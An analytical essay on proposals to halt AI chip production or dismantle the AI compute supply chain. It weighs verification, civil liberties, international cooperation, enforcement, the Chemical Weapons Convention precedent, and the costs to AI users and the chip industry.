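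A production halt needs the least policing, mainly because it forbids less than the alternatives. Companies could still train models with the chips they have. If governments also limited training, inspectors would again have to find the chips and monitor their use.

Dismantling the supply chain and decommissioning existing chips together would save inspectors more work. An inspector who found a running AI chip would not need to know what it was computing, because running it at all would break the rules. A hidden data centre would also be easier to notice once the legal ones stopped using so much electricity. But owners would have more reason to hide their chips, because they would lose any they declared, whereas a monitored halt would let them keep using declared chips. Krueger's proposal to buy back chips is meant to counter this.

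The search would be much the same under both policies. The treaty notes on If Anyone Builds It suggest that intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that finding groups of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult. Investigators would use sales records, satellite images and tips from employees. They might have to visit every aluminium smelter, since a smelter uses enough electricity to disguise a data centre.

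MIRI's researchers also rated how ready the technology is for each task. They found no technical obstacle to spotting new fabs or confirming that a fab has shut down, and satellites and electricity records can help with this. Inspecting a working fab still needs significant development, and monitoring through devices inside the chips has no working prototype. But they also gave their top rating to simple controls at data centres, such as kill switches and limits on connections. On their ratings, governments could begin a basic version of either policy now, but a monitored halt would need many more inspectors for as long as it lasted.

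### Surveillance and civil liberties

Krueger's April 2026 essay, *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, argues that getting rid of AI hardware would avoid both government mass surveillance and bioweapon attacks by terrorists. It criticises the documentary *The AI Doc* for offering a choice between the two. Governments might have to watch former chip workers, but not the general public. Krueger expects delay to lead to far more surveillance, because governments would have to police smaller and smaller computers as dangerous AI became cheaper to build.

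Some critics reply that shutting down a multitrillion-dollar industry, enforcing the shutdown worldwide and policing rogue engineers would require the surveillance state that Krueger wants to avoid. MIRI estimates that the main AI hardware companies employ around a million people, although only a few thousand may be crucial researchers. But rogue engineers could not make an advanced chip without a fab, rare machines and hundreds of suppliers, so governments could mostly watch companies and shipments instead of people. Krueger therefore seems right that halting chipmaking would not require a surveillance state.

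The critics have a stronger case on old chips and AI research. Finding the last small groups of chips could mean searching universities, small businesses and perhaps homes. MIRI's proposed research ban would have governments interview AI researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. About 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies, by MIRI's estimate, but some 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. If the ban also covered research, governments would still have to do all of this after closing the fabs.

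*Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, an undated post online by July 2026, raises a different objection. In it, an expert who played a leading role in advising the US government on AI chip export controls describes spending months looking for a technical way to block only the riskiest uses of AI chips without invading other users' privacy. The adviser concluded that there probably isn't one. Inspectors can make sure that uranium goes only into power plants without monitoring electricity users, but an AI chip is itself a general-purpose tool. The adviser also fears that whoever controlled the world's chips could make an authoritarian government permanent.

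Since then, AMD's agreement to buy Taalas and Krueger's plan for a hardwired pause have drawn more attention to inference-only chips, which would prevent training without anyone having to monitor the user. But a user could ask an approved model for help with a cyberattack, so the adviser's conclusion still applies to inference.

The adviser's fear of concentrated power is a stronger objection to supervising chips than to removing them. Under a monitored halt, American and Chinese officials would decide who could use a very valuable resource, but they would have little left to control if all the chips were decommissioned. MIRI answers that the current course is more dangerous because a private company could build superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it.

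Scott Alexander defended chip regulation in Astral Codex Ten in July 2026, after critics called Plan A an Orwellian dystopia. Under Plan A, chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. Alexander compares this to the American rules on medicines such as Xanax, which annoy doctors and patients but leave most people alone. He estimates that chipmaking, now about as regulated as the typical American industry, would become more regulated than about 95% of industries. He adds that the Trump administration had already adopted rules in January 2026 that make chipmakers identify their customers, certify the customers' physical security and send chips to outside laboratories for testing. Those rules were part of a plan to sell certain chips to China, and hardly anyone objected to them on grounds of freedom.

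Alexander was defending a plan that keeps AI chips legal. A ban on owning them would be more like the ban on cocaine, which he says led to no-knock police raids and drug cartels. One important difference is that smugglers could not make new AI chips the way farmers can grow more coca. Once the fabs had closed, a black market could only trade existing chips, and it would shrink as they failed.

### Who would have to agree

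Halting chip production requires fewer willing governments than dismantling the supply chain. The supply chain outside China depends on several companies with no substitute, so a government that stopped one of them could eventually stop the rest of the chain. MIRI's researchers say a country might impose a halt alone as a last resort. Dismantling the whole chain would require each government to close its own factories, or someone else to destroy them.

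Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that Krueger looks mainly to the United States and China for enforcement. The United States would give up the most, because its companies own most of the world's AI computing power. MIRI lists the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of even a monitored halt. In return, the United States would gain assurance that China had stopped too. MIRI estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

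China has roughly a tenth of the world's AI computing power, so a halt would end a race in which it is behind. But it would have to abandon its expensive effort to make advanced chips without foreign help. Sparing older fabs would suit China, which has many of them, and other governments might object for that reason. An agreement between only the United States and China would not hold for long, so other countries would have to join. MIRI thinks the next country would catch up within a couple of years.

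Taiwan would lose its most valuable company and perhaps some of its security. Many people in Taiwan believe that the world's dependence on TSMC gives other countries a reason to defend the island. Closing the fabs would also remove one of China's reasons to seize Taiwan, but Taiwan would probably want security guarantees, which China would oppose. Taiwan's legal status is another difficulty, because few countries recognise it as a state. MIRI suggests copying the arrangement that covers Taiwan's nuclear power. Taiwan does not belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but says it is bound by the treaty's principles, and international inspectors visit its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the United States.

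The Netherlands would lose ASML and Germany would lose Zeiss and Trumpf, all leading manufacturers, but neither country would be giving up first place in AI. These companies also give both countries influence. The blog post *The EU could hold AI capabilities development hostage* argues that European governments could stop exporting EUV machines. That would prevent new fabs from opening but wouldn't close those that already have their machines. The United States also has influence over ASML, because ASML's light sources come from San Diego.

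South Korea earns a great deal from high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce. If production were halted, SK Hynix and Samsung could make ordinary memory instead, but dismantling the supply chain might close their newest plants. Japan would lose Rapidus, the chipmaker it has spent billions of dollars to create, and much of the market for its chipmaking tools and materials. Both countries rely on American military protection, which would give them a reason to follow an American decision.

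If the danger is real, everyone would benefit from a ban, but a few countries would bear most of the industry's losses. That is why Krueger wants governments to buy out the companies. American taxpayers would in effect have to pay to close factories in Taiwan and the Netherlands. For companies in the United States, the Constitution already requires compensation when the government takes their property. Payments would do less to address Taiwan's worries about security or China's wish to stop depending on foreign chips.

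### Countries that refuse

MIRI's draft treaty would deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that did not join. If a country appeared to be working on superintelligence, members would normally start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. They could then sabotage the project with cyberattacks or seize its chips and, as a last resort, bomb the hardware. A government that attacked would have to say publicly what would make it stop, and could not use the attack to take territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

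Governments have used such methods against nuclear programmes. The United States and Israel reportedly used a computer virus, Stuxnet, to destroy Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010, and both bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. But North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

Dismantling would make it easier to stop most countries that refuse to cooperate, because rebuilding would take long enough for others to try sanctions before force. Under a monitored halt, a country could expel the inspectors and start training on its own chips the same day. In its draft, MIRI asks a country that leaves to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its chips and chipmaking equipment, but a government determined to build superintelligence might do neither. Governments could add kill switches that let the United States and China shut down each other's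 chips. MIRI mentions this option but leaves it out of the draft.

None of this would work well against the United States or China. Both have nuclear weapons, so bombing their data centres could start a catastrophic war. The draft also lets each veto surprise inspections, including those on its own territory. If one refused an inspection, the other would have to rely on its spies. If either government kept its fabs from the start, the other would be unlikely to dismantle its own. Krueger accepts that governments might turn to force if they fail to cooperate, and sees that as a reason to negotiate before an AI disaster makes them desperate.

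### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Rival states dismantled an industry under inspection through the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and has 193 members. Each member had to declare its chemical weapons and the plants that had made them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that members declared 97 such plants and that inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. Owners converted others to peaceful uses. The United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stockpiles in July 2023.

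The Chemical Weapons Convention set deadlines for destroying a growing share of each stockpile, so neither the United States nor Russia had to destroy everything at once and trust the other to do the same. Governments could also remove AI chips in stages. But destroying the chemical weapons took 26 years, and both countries missed the final deadline of 2012. The world's stock of AI chips is growing so quickly that removing them that slowly would not work unless production stopped first.

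The convention's record on cheating is mixed. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and gave up its declared weapons, yet international investigators found that its air force used sarin, a nerve agent, again in 2017. The convention allows surprise inspections like those in MIRI's draft, but no member asked for one in the first 25 years. The convention survived Syria's violation, but MIRI's treaty would have to work much better, because MIRI thinks humanity might not survive a single violation of a ban on superintelligence.

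The comparison with chemical weapons also fails because few armies still wanted them and no ordinary customers depended on them, whereas more than a billion people use AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention left the wider chemical industry open and sends inspectors to it. In that respect it is closer to a monitored halt than to dismantling, which would close factories that also make chips for phones and laptops. Chips are easier to control in another respect, because no cult could make an H100, whereas the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made sarin in the 1990s.

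### The political position in late 2026

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has agreed to any halt. After a meeting at the White House in September 2026, both announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). President Trump said then that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). MIRI's plan for reaching a treaty includes a communication channel among its early steps and leaves negotiations over training limits to a later stage.

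Shortly before Trump and Xi Jinping met in September, Gewirtz and Sheehan judged in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (2026) that the two countries were not ready to slow down but had plenty to discuss. When the two leaders next met, in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that American companies still needed to keep their lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The same week, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

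Bessent also said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy, because it was trying to develop its own. If China succeeds, a later dismantling would have to include a second complete supply chain that the United States and its allies could not shut down by withholding machines or parts.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced in September, would go much further than the White House. It proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who break its rules and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place, and would make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban through international agreements and export controls. The sponsors' summary of the bill does not mention stopping chip production. Trump and Xi are due to meet again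 in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they still have tariff cuts and a trade truce to settle.

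## The AI uses that would be lost

Krueger writes in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* that the main thing consumers would give up is "just AI". OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. Under a ban, people could lose what they do with AI today, the extra use that more chips would have allowed, and uses nobody has invented yet. Decommissioning existing chips would remove all of these at once. A production halt would leave most of today's use in place for years, so it would mainly prevent growth.

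### What AI chips do now

Chatbots and agents use less of the world's AI hardware than one might expect. Epoch AI estimated in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the five developers with the most computing power together used less than half of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Smaller AI companies and cloud customers used much of the rest. Other chips generate images and sound, run models for biology and robotics, or choose which posts and advertisements people see. Outside analysts thought that about half of Meta's chips ran these recommender systems in mid-2025. Decommissioning would therefore affect people who have never used a chatbot, though social networks could go back to simpler methods that run on ordinary processors.

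The leading developers also use many of their chips for research. OpenAI divided its computing power in 2025 about evenly between research and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If a government halted chip production and banned large training runs, OpenAI could roughly double its capacity for serving users by reassigning its research chips.

### How capacity would change

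If a tenth of AI chips fail each year and nobody can replace them, the share left after t years is 0.9ᵗ, or 59% after five years. Ten percent is slightly above the highest rate estimated from Meta's failure records. The table compares this decline with what might happen without a ban, with the level on the day of the ban set to 1.

| Policy | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
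| Decommissioning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Production halt, 10% of chips failing yearly | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| No ban, chip sales steady at the mid-2026 pace, 10% failing yearly | 1.7 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| No ban, computing power growing 2.6-fold a year | 2.6 | 18 | 119 |
| No ban, capacity to run agents growing 4.6-fold a year | 4.6 | 97 | 2,060 |

The last row uses the growth rate from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, calculated from chip sales and a measure of how well each chip runs AI agents. Neither of the last two rows is a forecast. Spending on AI hardware is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI doubts that such growth can last unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster. But even if chip sales never grew again, five years after a production halt the world would have about a seventh of the capacity it would otherwise have had.

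OpenAI could soften the decline by using its research chips to serve users. If it moved them all on the day of the ban, its capacity for serving users would still be 18% above the starting level after five years and would fall below that level after about six and a half years.

People would notice a shortage much sooner, because they keep finding more uses for AI. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives rough measures of demand that grow about tenfold a year, while the capacity of the world's chips grows 3.4-fold. If supply met all demand on the day of a halt and demand kept growing tenfold a year, the remaining chips could meet only about 9% of what people would want at the old prices a year later. Prices would rise, and many people would use less.

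Much of the lost growth would be in work done by agents. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, projected chip production through 2027 from shipments of high-bandwidth memory. They found that the chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the best current models, or about 1.9 billion using a cheaper one. Running day and night, the more capable agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time workers. A halt now would prevent only the part of this work that depends on chips not yet made. An hour of an agent's time may also be worth much less than an hour of a person's, and Li and Bye warn that companies may have more agents than there is work for.

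Krueger's later plan for a hardwired pause would let AI use continue and even grow, but any use that needed a new model would have to wait for new chips.

### How far better methods would make up for missing chips

A halt would leave fewer chips, but each could do more if engineers kept finding more efficient ways to run models. If the computing power needed for a given answer fell by a factor of 1.3 a year, the surviving chips could produce 2.2 times as many answers after five years as all the chips did at the start. If it halved each year, they could produce 19 times as many.

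Prices have fallen much faster than that. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could answer 75% of the questions on a hard science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The decline in cost for a given score slows with time, to about 4.7-fold a year after two years.

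These are falls in price, so they overstate how much the number of chips needed has fallen. Companies charge extra for a new ability until competitors match it, and some may sell AI below cost to win customers. Better chips also lower prices, but Epoch AI estimates that chips have become only about 30% more cost-effective each year, which accounts for little of a 13-fold fall. Much of the rest comes from training small models to do what large ones did before.

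Research that would let a shrinking stock of chips serve more people would also help a covert project make do with fewer, which poses a problem for anyone designing a ban. If governments banned the research as well, they would lose much of the saving in chips. Some techniques are less worrying because they mainly help with running finished models. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model guesses the next several words and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this lets the same chips produce 1.6 to 2 times as much text, but most large providers probably use it already.

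### What AI is worth to its users

Most people pay nothing for AI, so company revenue is a poor measure of its value. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,900 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for money. Each person received an offer of one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random. The researchers used the share who accepted each amount to estimate how many users would turn down any given sum. The average user would need $124.50 a month to give up AI, though half would accept about $11. Multiplying the average by 115 million adult users and twelve months gives $172 billion a year. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, reports that the total had risen to $183 billion by July because more people used AI, although the value per user had fallen slightly.

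The survey's estimate could be too high or too low. The offers were hypothetical, and people may name different sums when the money is real. The researchers capped the value they counted for each person at $500, though 12% of users refused even that amount. People may also have forgotten about the AI inside search engines and customer-service systems. A permanent ban could hurt more than twelve separate months without AI, though people might adapt by going back to older tools.

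Consumer spending on AI is much lower. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, examined the card payments of 174 million American consumers and found that about 2.9% paid for a major AI service in April 2026, nearly all of them on plans costing $30 a month or less. British consumers spend over £1 billion a year on AI products, or about £15 per person, according to the University of Warwick's *UK consumer spending on AI now over £1 billion per year* (2026). Free versions are good enough for most people, so low spending does not prove that AI is worth little to them. Egan and colleagues also found that customers care much less about which AI they use than about having one at all, so they would probably not mind much if a shortage forced companies to offer fewer models.

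These surveys leave out what AI is worth to employers. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and beginners gained the most. In a 2023 experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, professionals who could use ChatGPT finished short writing tasks about 40% faster, and graders rated their work more highly. Both studies used models far weaker than today's, which can often complete a software task that would take a skilled person a day.

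*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by Federal Reserve economists, found that AI's effects on American productivity and jobs still appeared small in mid-2026, when most firms used AI lightly or not at all. If that is right, switching off AI today would reduce national output only a little, although it would badly hurt some companies that had reorganised around it. The larger economic loss would be the uses that most firms have not yet adopted.

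### What rationing would cut first

A shortage would affect some uses more than others. Economists distinguish a product's average value from its marginal value, which is the value of the least important use, the one people would drop if they had slightly less of the product. For AI the two differ greatly. The curve that Brynjolfsson and colleagues fitted implies that the 41% of users who value AI least would each give it up for under $5 a month and together account for less than 1% of its total value to consumers, while the fifth who value it most account for about four-fifths. In an earlier American survey presented by Collis, one of Brynjolfsson's co-authors, 44% of users would have given up AI for $1.

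Five years into a production halt, the world could have 41% fewer chips and still keep nearly all the value of AI, if the cuts fell on the least valuable uses. Dropping the users who care least would not be enough, because they probably use AI rarely, so dropping 41% of users would free far less than 41% of the chips. To save enough computing power, companies would have to limit long tasks or give people smaller models. Epoch AI expects everyday users to move to smaller models even without a halt, because demand is outgrowing supply.

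An equal ration of AI use for everyone on Earth would be surprisingly large. Epoch AI estimated how much text Nvidia's newest chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a strong open-weight model. Each person could get about 7 million tokens (word fragments) a month in answers to short questions, or 150,000 for long agent tasks, which give the model much more to read. If 59% of those chips remained, each person could still get about 4 million tokens a month in answers to short questions, enough to fill seven hours of reading a day.

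People could therefore keep having ordinary conversations with AI long after a production halt, but agents would quickly become scarce. Apple reportedly lets some of its software engineers spend up to $300 a day on AI, which would buy about 5 million tokens from a leading model. If tokens were shared equally, one engineer using that many every working day would use up the shares of at least fifteen people, and perhaps hundreds.

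Letting prices rise would be simpler than giving everyone a ration, but it would favour whoever could pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that income was only weakly related to how much compensation people wanted for losing AI. Poorer users may therefore value it about as much as richer ones, yet they would be the first to give it up as prices rose. Social media companies might also outbid hospitals for chips, because better-targeted advertising earns a lot of money. A government could instead reserve chips for medicine and science, but officials would then decide who may use AI.

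Rationing would not help after a full decommissioning, because no AI chips would be left. Decommissioning would give up the value of every use that needs AI chips, whereas the loss from a production halt depends mostly on the value of additional chips, at least while plenty remain.

### Uses that need few AI chips

Some of the most valuable uses of AI might survive even if chip production stopped and the supply chain were dismantled. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast-cancer screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read every X-ray. In the other, an AI system scored each X-ray for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the low-risk X-rays and two read the high-risk ones.

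In a trial of breast cancer screening, radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% in the standard group, without more false alarms. Earlier results showed that AI reduced the number of readings radiologists did by 44%. The trial's main measure was the rate of cancers found between screenings, which are often ones that screening missed. This rate was 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without, a 12% difference that could be due to chance. The trial is strong evidence that AI saves radiologists' time without making screening worse, but it has not yet shown that AI saves lives.

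Software that reads mammograms probably doesn't need an AI chip. ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, performs about 8 billion operations on a small photograph. A mammogram has about 150 times as many pixels, so the four images in an examination would take roughly 5 trillion operations. An ordinary laptop can do that in a few seconds. A hospital whose supplier runs the software in a data centre would have to move it to local computers. The move might require new safety approvals but no banned hardware. Training an improved version would be harder, though a few good gaming graphics cards might be enough.

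AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, needed very little computing power by today's standards. DeepMind trained the 2020 version for a few weeks on chips with a combined rated speed of about eight H100s. MIRI's draft treaty would allow a group of chips that size even outside monitored sites, so biologists could keep developing tools like AlphaFold under a monitored halt or a production halt. A strict decommissioning would force them to use gaming cards and scientific computers, if the rules spared those. It might also prevent some inventions without anyone knowing.

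Driverless cars carry their own computers, so shutting down data centres would not stop them unless the ban also covered car chips. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo analysed its own record, but injury crashes are hard to hide and the mileage is large. The cars still have weaknesses, and California barred them from freeways in November after several entered a construction closure. Waymo gives about half a million rides a week, a tiny share of all car travel, so most of the safety benefit would come from cars not yet built. A ban on their computers, or on the data-centre chips Waymo uses to improve its software, would delay much of that benefit.

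People could also keep chatbots on their own computers. For each word it produces, a computer has to read from memory the weights the model is using. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up 4 gigabytes. A laptop that reads 100 gigabytes a second can read the whole model 25 times a second, which produces text faster than most people read. OpenAI designed the smaller of its two 2025 open-weight models to run on devices with 16 gigabytes of memory. Such models can translate, edit letters and answer many everyday questions, but they store fewer facts and make more mistakes than larger models.

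The strongest models are impractical to run at home. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes even when compressed. Data centres can run it cheaply because they read the weights once and use them for many people at the same time, whereas a home computer has to do all that reading for one person. Epoch AI calculated that a rack of 72 chips becomes more efficient as more people share it, up to about 870. Without AI chips, companies could still run large models on ordinary servers, but slowly and at a much higher price.

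### Uses that depend on the strongest models

Mathematicians would lose a tool that has recently helped solve major problems. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, and the community behind the proof-checking language Lean certified it the next day. The same month, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that settled how quickly computers can multiply very large grids of numbers. Epoch AI found that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. In biology the share was 17%.

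Surveys of today's users cannot measure the value of such discoveries, because most of the benefit goes to other people and may arrive decades later. The rise from 4% to 25% in four months also shows how quickly a use can become important. Decommissioning existing chips in April would have prevented most of that research. A production halt probably would not have, because the world already had over 20 million H100-equivalents by then and mathematicians were using only a small part of them.

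Software security could also gain a lot from more computing power. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic used Claude to write machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years, and verifying seL4, the core of one operating system, took 20 person-years. The new proofs cover only particular properties, such as that a test program cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. Attackers can also use AI to find flaws, and GLM 5.3 has built attacks on Firefox. Decommissioning would deprive both defenders and attackers of their best tools, unless the attackers had hidden chips.

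### Harms that would also stop or slow

Many people would welcome some of these losses. Sanders cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good and 70% thought it would lead to fewer jobs. The Federal Reserve economists found only small and mixed effects on employment so far, so switching off today's AI would probably bring back few jobs. A production halt could still prevent many future job losses by stopping the supply of chips for the hundreds of millions of agents that companies hope to run. But AI's supporters also expect much of its benefit to come from those agents.

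A ban on AI chips would do less to stop fraud, such as forged photographs, than to stop long scientific projects. The streaming service Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) that it received nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. In 2025, up to 85% of streams of these tracks were fraudulent, which usually means that automated accounts play the music to collect royalties. Decommissioning would make such fraud more expensive, but people can generate music, fake voices and convincing pictures on a gaming computer. In Epoch AI's tests, American adults recognised AI images from recent models only 54% of the time, little better than guessing.

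There might also be fewer cyberattacks, though it is not clear that AI has made them more common. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed American adults in June and September 2026, after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and found no detectable rise in the share who had experienced a cyber incident.

The effects on learning depend on how students use AI. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (Education Week, 2026) describes a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, only 52 of which could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. Losing AI might therefore help students who copy its answers and hurt those who use it as a tutor. Schools can discourage copying without halting AI chip production. In September, New York City and Los Angeles announced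 bans on some or all student use.

Dependence on AI is hard to count as either a benefit or a harm. Sanders reports that 72% of American teenagers have used AI companions and that more than half use them regularly. A teenager who would demand $500 to give up a companion might be getting a lot out of it or might be unable to stop using it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate leaves out addiction and lost expertise.

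Some people may also use AI mainly because others do. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn et al., 2023) found that university students would need to be paid about $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks if other students stayed, but would pay $28 to have everyone leave, including themselves. The AI survey asked people about giving up AI by themselves, while a ban would also take it from their classmates and competitors. The true loss could therefore be smaller for students and job applicants who use AI to keep up, though this would make little difference to someone who uses it to understand a medical letter.

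Data centres would use less electricity under a ban. Sanders points to one that Meta is building in Louisiana, which will use as much electricity as 1.6 million homes. Decommissioning would free power at once, while a production halt would mainly keep demand from growing further.

### Who would lose most

Frequent users would lose the most by their own account. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that, among otherwise similar people, regular users placed a median value on AI about $37 a month higher than infrequent users did. People who used it at work or for technical help such as coding also valued it more. Many of these people have other advantages. Michael Blank of Stanford found that younger and wealthier households were more likely to use ChatGPT (described in Waikar, 2026). Households that used it got more done on chores such as paying bills and had more leisure time. A programmer who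 lost AI would work more slowly but could still write code.

Some people could lose help they cannot get elsewhere. A blind person may use AI to read a label when nobody else is home. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer may use it to understand an eviction notice, and a patient far from a clinic may ask it whether a symptom is urgent. AI sometimes gets such things wrong, but the alternative may be no help at all. Small models that run on a phone or laptop could do part of this work for people who own a good enough device.

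What people lost would also depend on where they live. Most AI chips are in the United States, and people in many other countries depend on them through the internet. Under a production halt, the American government might reserve scarce capacity for its own hospitals and companies, much as governments reserved vaccines for their own people in 2021. People in poor countries have fewer doctors and teachers to turn to instead, and they would have little say in how the United States allocated its chips.

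## The costs to the chip industry, financial markets and other users of chips

Krueger's claim that consumers would mainly give up "just AI" would be roughly true if governments banned only AI chips. It becomes less true as a ban covers more of the chip industry, because phones, laptops, servers and cars use chips from many of the same factories. Much of the cost therefore depends on whether TSMC would close entirely, which a reader asked Krueger.

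### Who else uses the production lines

TSMC's revenue was $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (张, *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*). High-performance computing brought in 68% of this and phones 21%. Cars and small connected devices brought in 4% each, according to the company's October 2026 earnings call.

The high-performance category overstates AI's share because, as TweakTown's *TSMC posts $33.1 billion for the quarter, its best quarter in history* (2025) points out, it also includes desktop and laptop processors. Morgan put AI at about a third of TSMC's revenue. A ban could cost the company more than that, since AI data centres also need ordinary processors and networking chips.

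So far AI has added to TSMC's other business instead of displacing it. Phone chips brought in about $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2025, or 30% of the company's $33.1 billion revenue, and almost the same amount a year later. Revenue from high-performance computing grew from about $19 billion to $32 billion over that year, which was nearly all of the company's growth.

The same equipment can make AI chips and other chips. According to Heise's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*, TSMC made Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips in its 5-nanometre generation, while Apple and MediaTek used 3-nanometre lines. TSMC said in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it was converting 5-nanometre tools to 3-nanometre production and shifting capacity among its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines.

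Memory makers face a similar choice, because high-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes up wafers that could become ordinary memory for phones and laptops. The shortage has sharply raised their profits. 권 (2026), in *TSMC, 3분기 매출 62.7조원 '사상 최대'…시장 전망치 웃돌아*, reports that Samsung's quarterly operating profit rose almost ninefold in a year to 107.4 trillion won, or about $80 billion. TSMC said that rising component prices were hurting demand for consumer goods, so people who never use AI are already paying more for phones because of it.

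Scientific computing takes only a small share of AI chips. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests estimating that share by assuming that AI accounts for almost all of the recent boom in Nvidia's data-centre sales. Those sales were about $15 billion in the year to January 2023 and $89 billion in a single quarter of 2026. Even if none of the earlier sales were for AI and those customers still spend as much, they would account for only about 4% of sales at the 2026 rate. But weather centres and physics laboratories would still have trouble replacing their machines.

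### Three possible bans

The table compares a ban on AI chips alone with two bans that would close fabs. The last column covers only TSMC and uses its rate of sales in the third quarter of 2026.

| What governments close | What stops | What gets dearer | What gets cheaper | TSMC sales lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip production only | New AI chips and AI servers | Scientific supercomputers, perhaps gaming graphics cards | Memory, phones, laptops | $60 billion or more |
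| All fabs that use EUV machines | Also the newest phone, laptop and server processors | Phones, computers and probably memory | Little, apart from older chipmaking equipment | About $130 billion |
| All fabs at 28 nanometres and newer | Also nearly all of today's phone and computer processors, and many car chips | Cars, appliances, medical equipment, used electronics | Very little | More than $150 billion |

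A ban on AI chips alone would probably make phones and laptops cheaper for a few years. If a fifth of memory wafers go to the high-bandwidth memory used with AI chips, switching them to ordinary memory would increase the supply of ordinary memory by a quarter. AI companies would also stop buying ordinary memory for new servers. TSMC would have spare capacity because, according to 张, it is building or equipping about 20 fabs at once instead of its usual four or five. Gaming graphics cards might be an exception, because people who could no longer buy AI chips would want them. Cryptocurrency miners helped drive up the price of these cards in 2021.

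*If Anyone Builds It* says that stopping specialised AI chips need not have much effect on consumer hardware, and TSMC's spending in 2019 supports this. Phones brought in about half of the company's $35 billion revenue that year, and it was able to prepare its 5-nanometre generation while spending about $15 billion on new capacity. Phone chips might still improve more slowly without AI companies to share the cost of development. TSMC's capital budget for 2026 is $60 billion to $64 billion, far more than the $39 billion or so that phone makers spend there in a year, but much of that budget is for expansion to serve AI.

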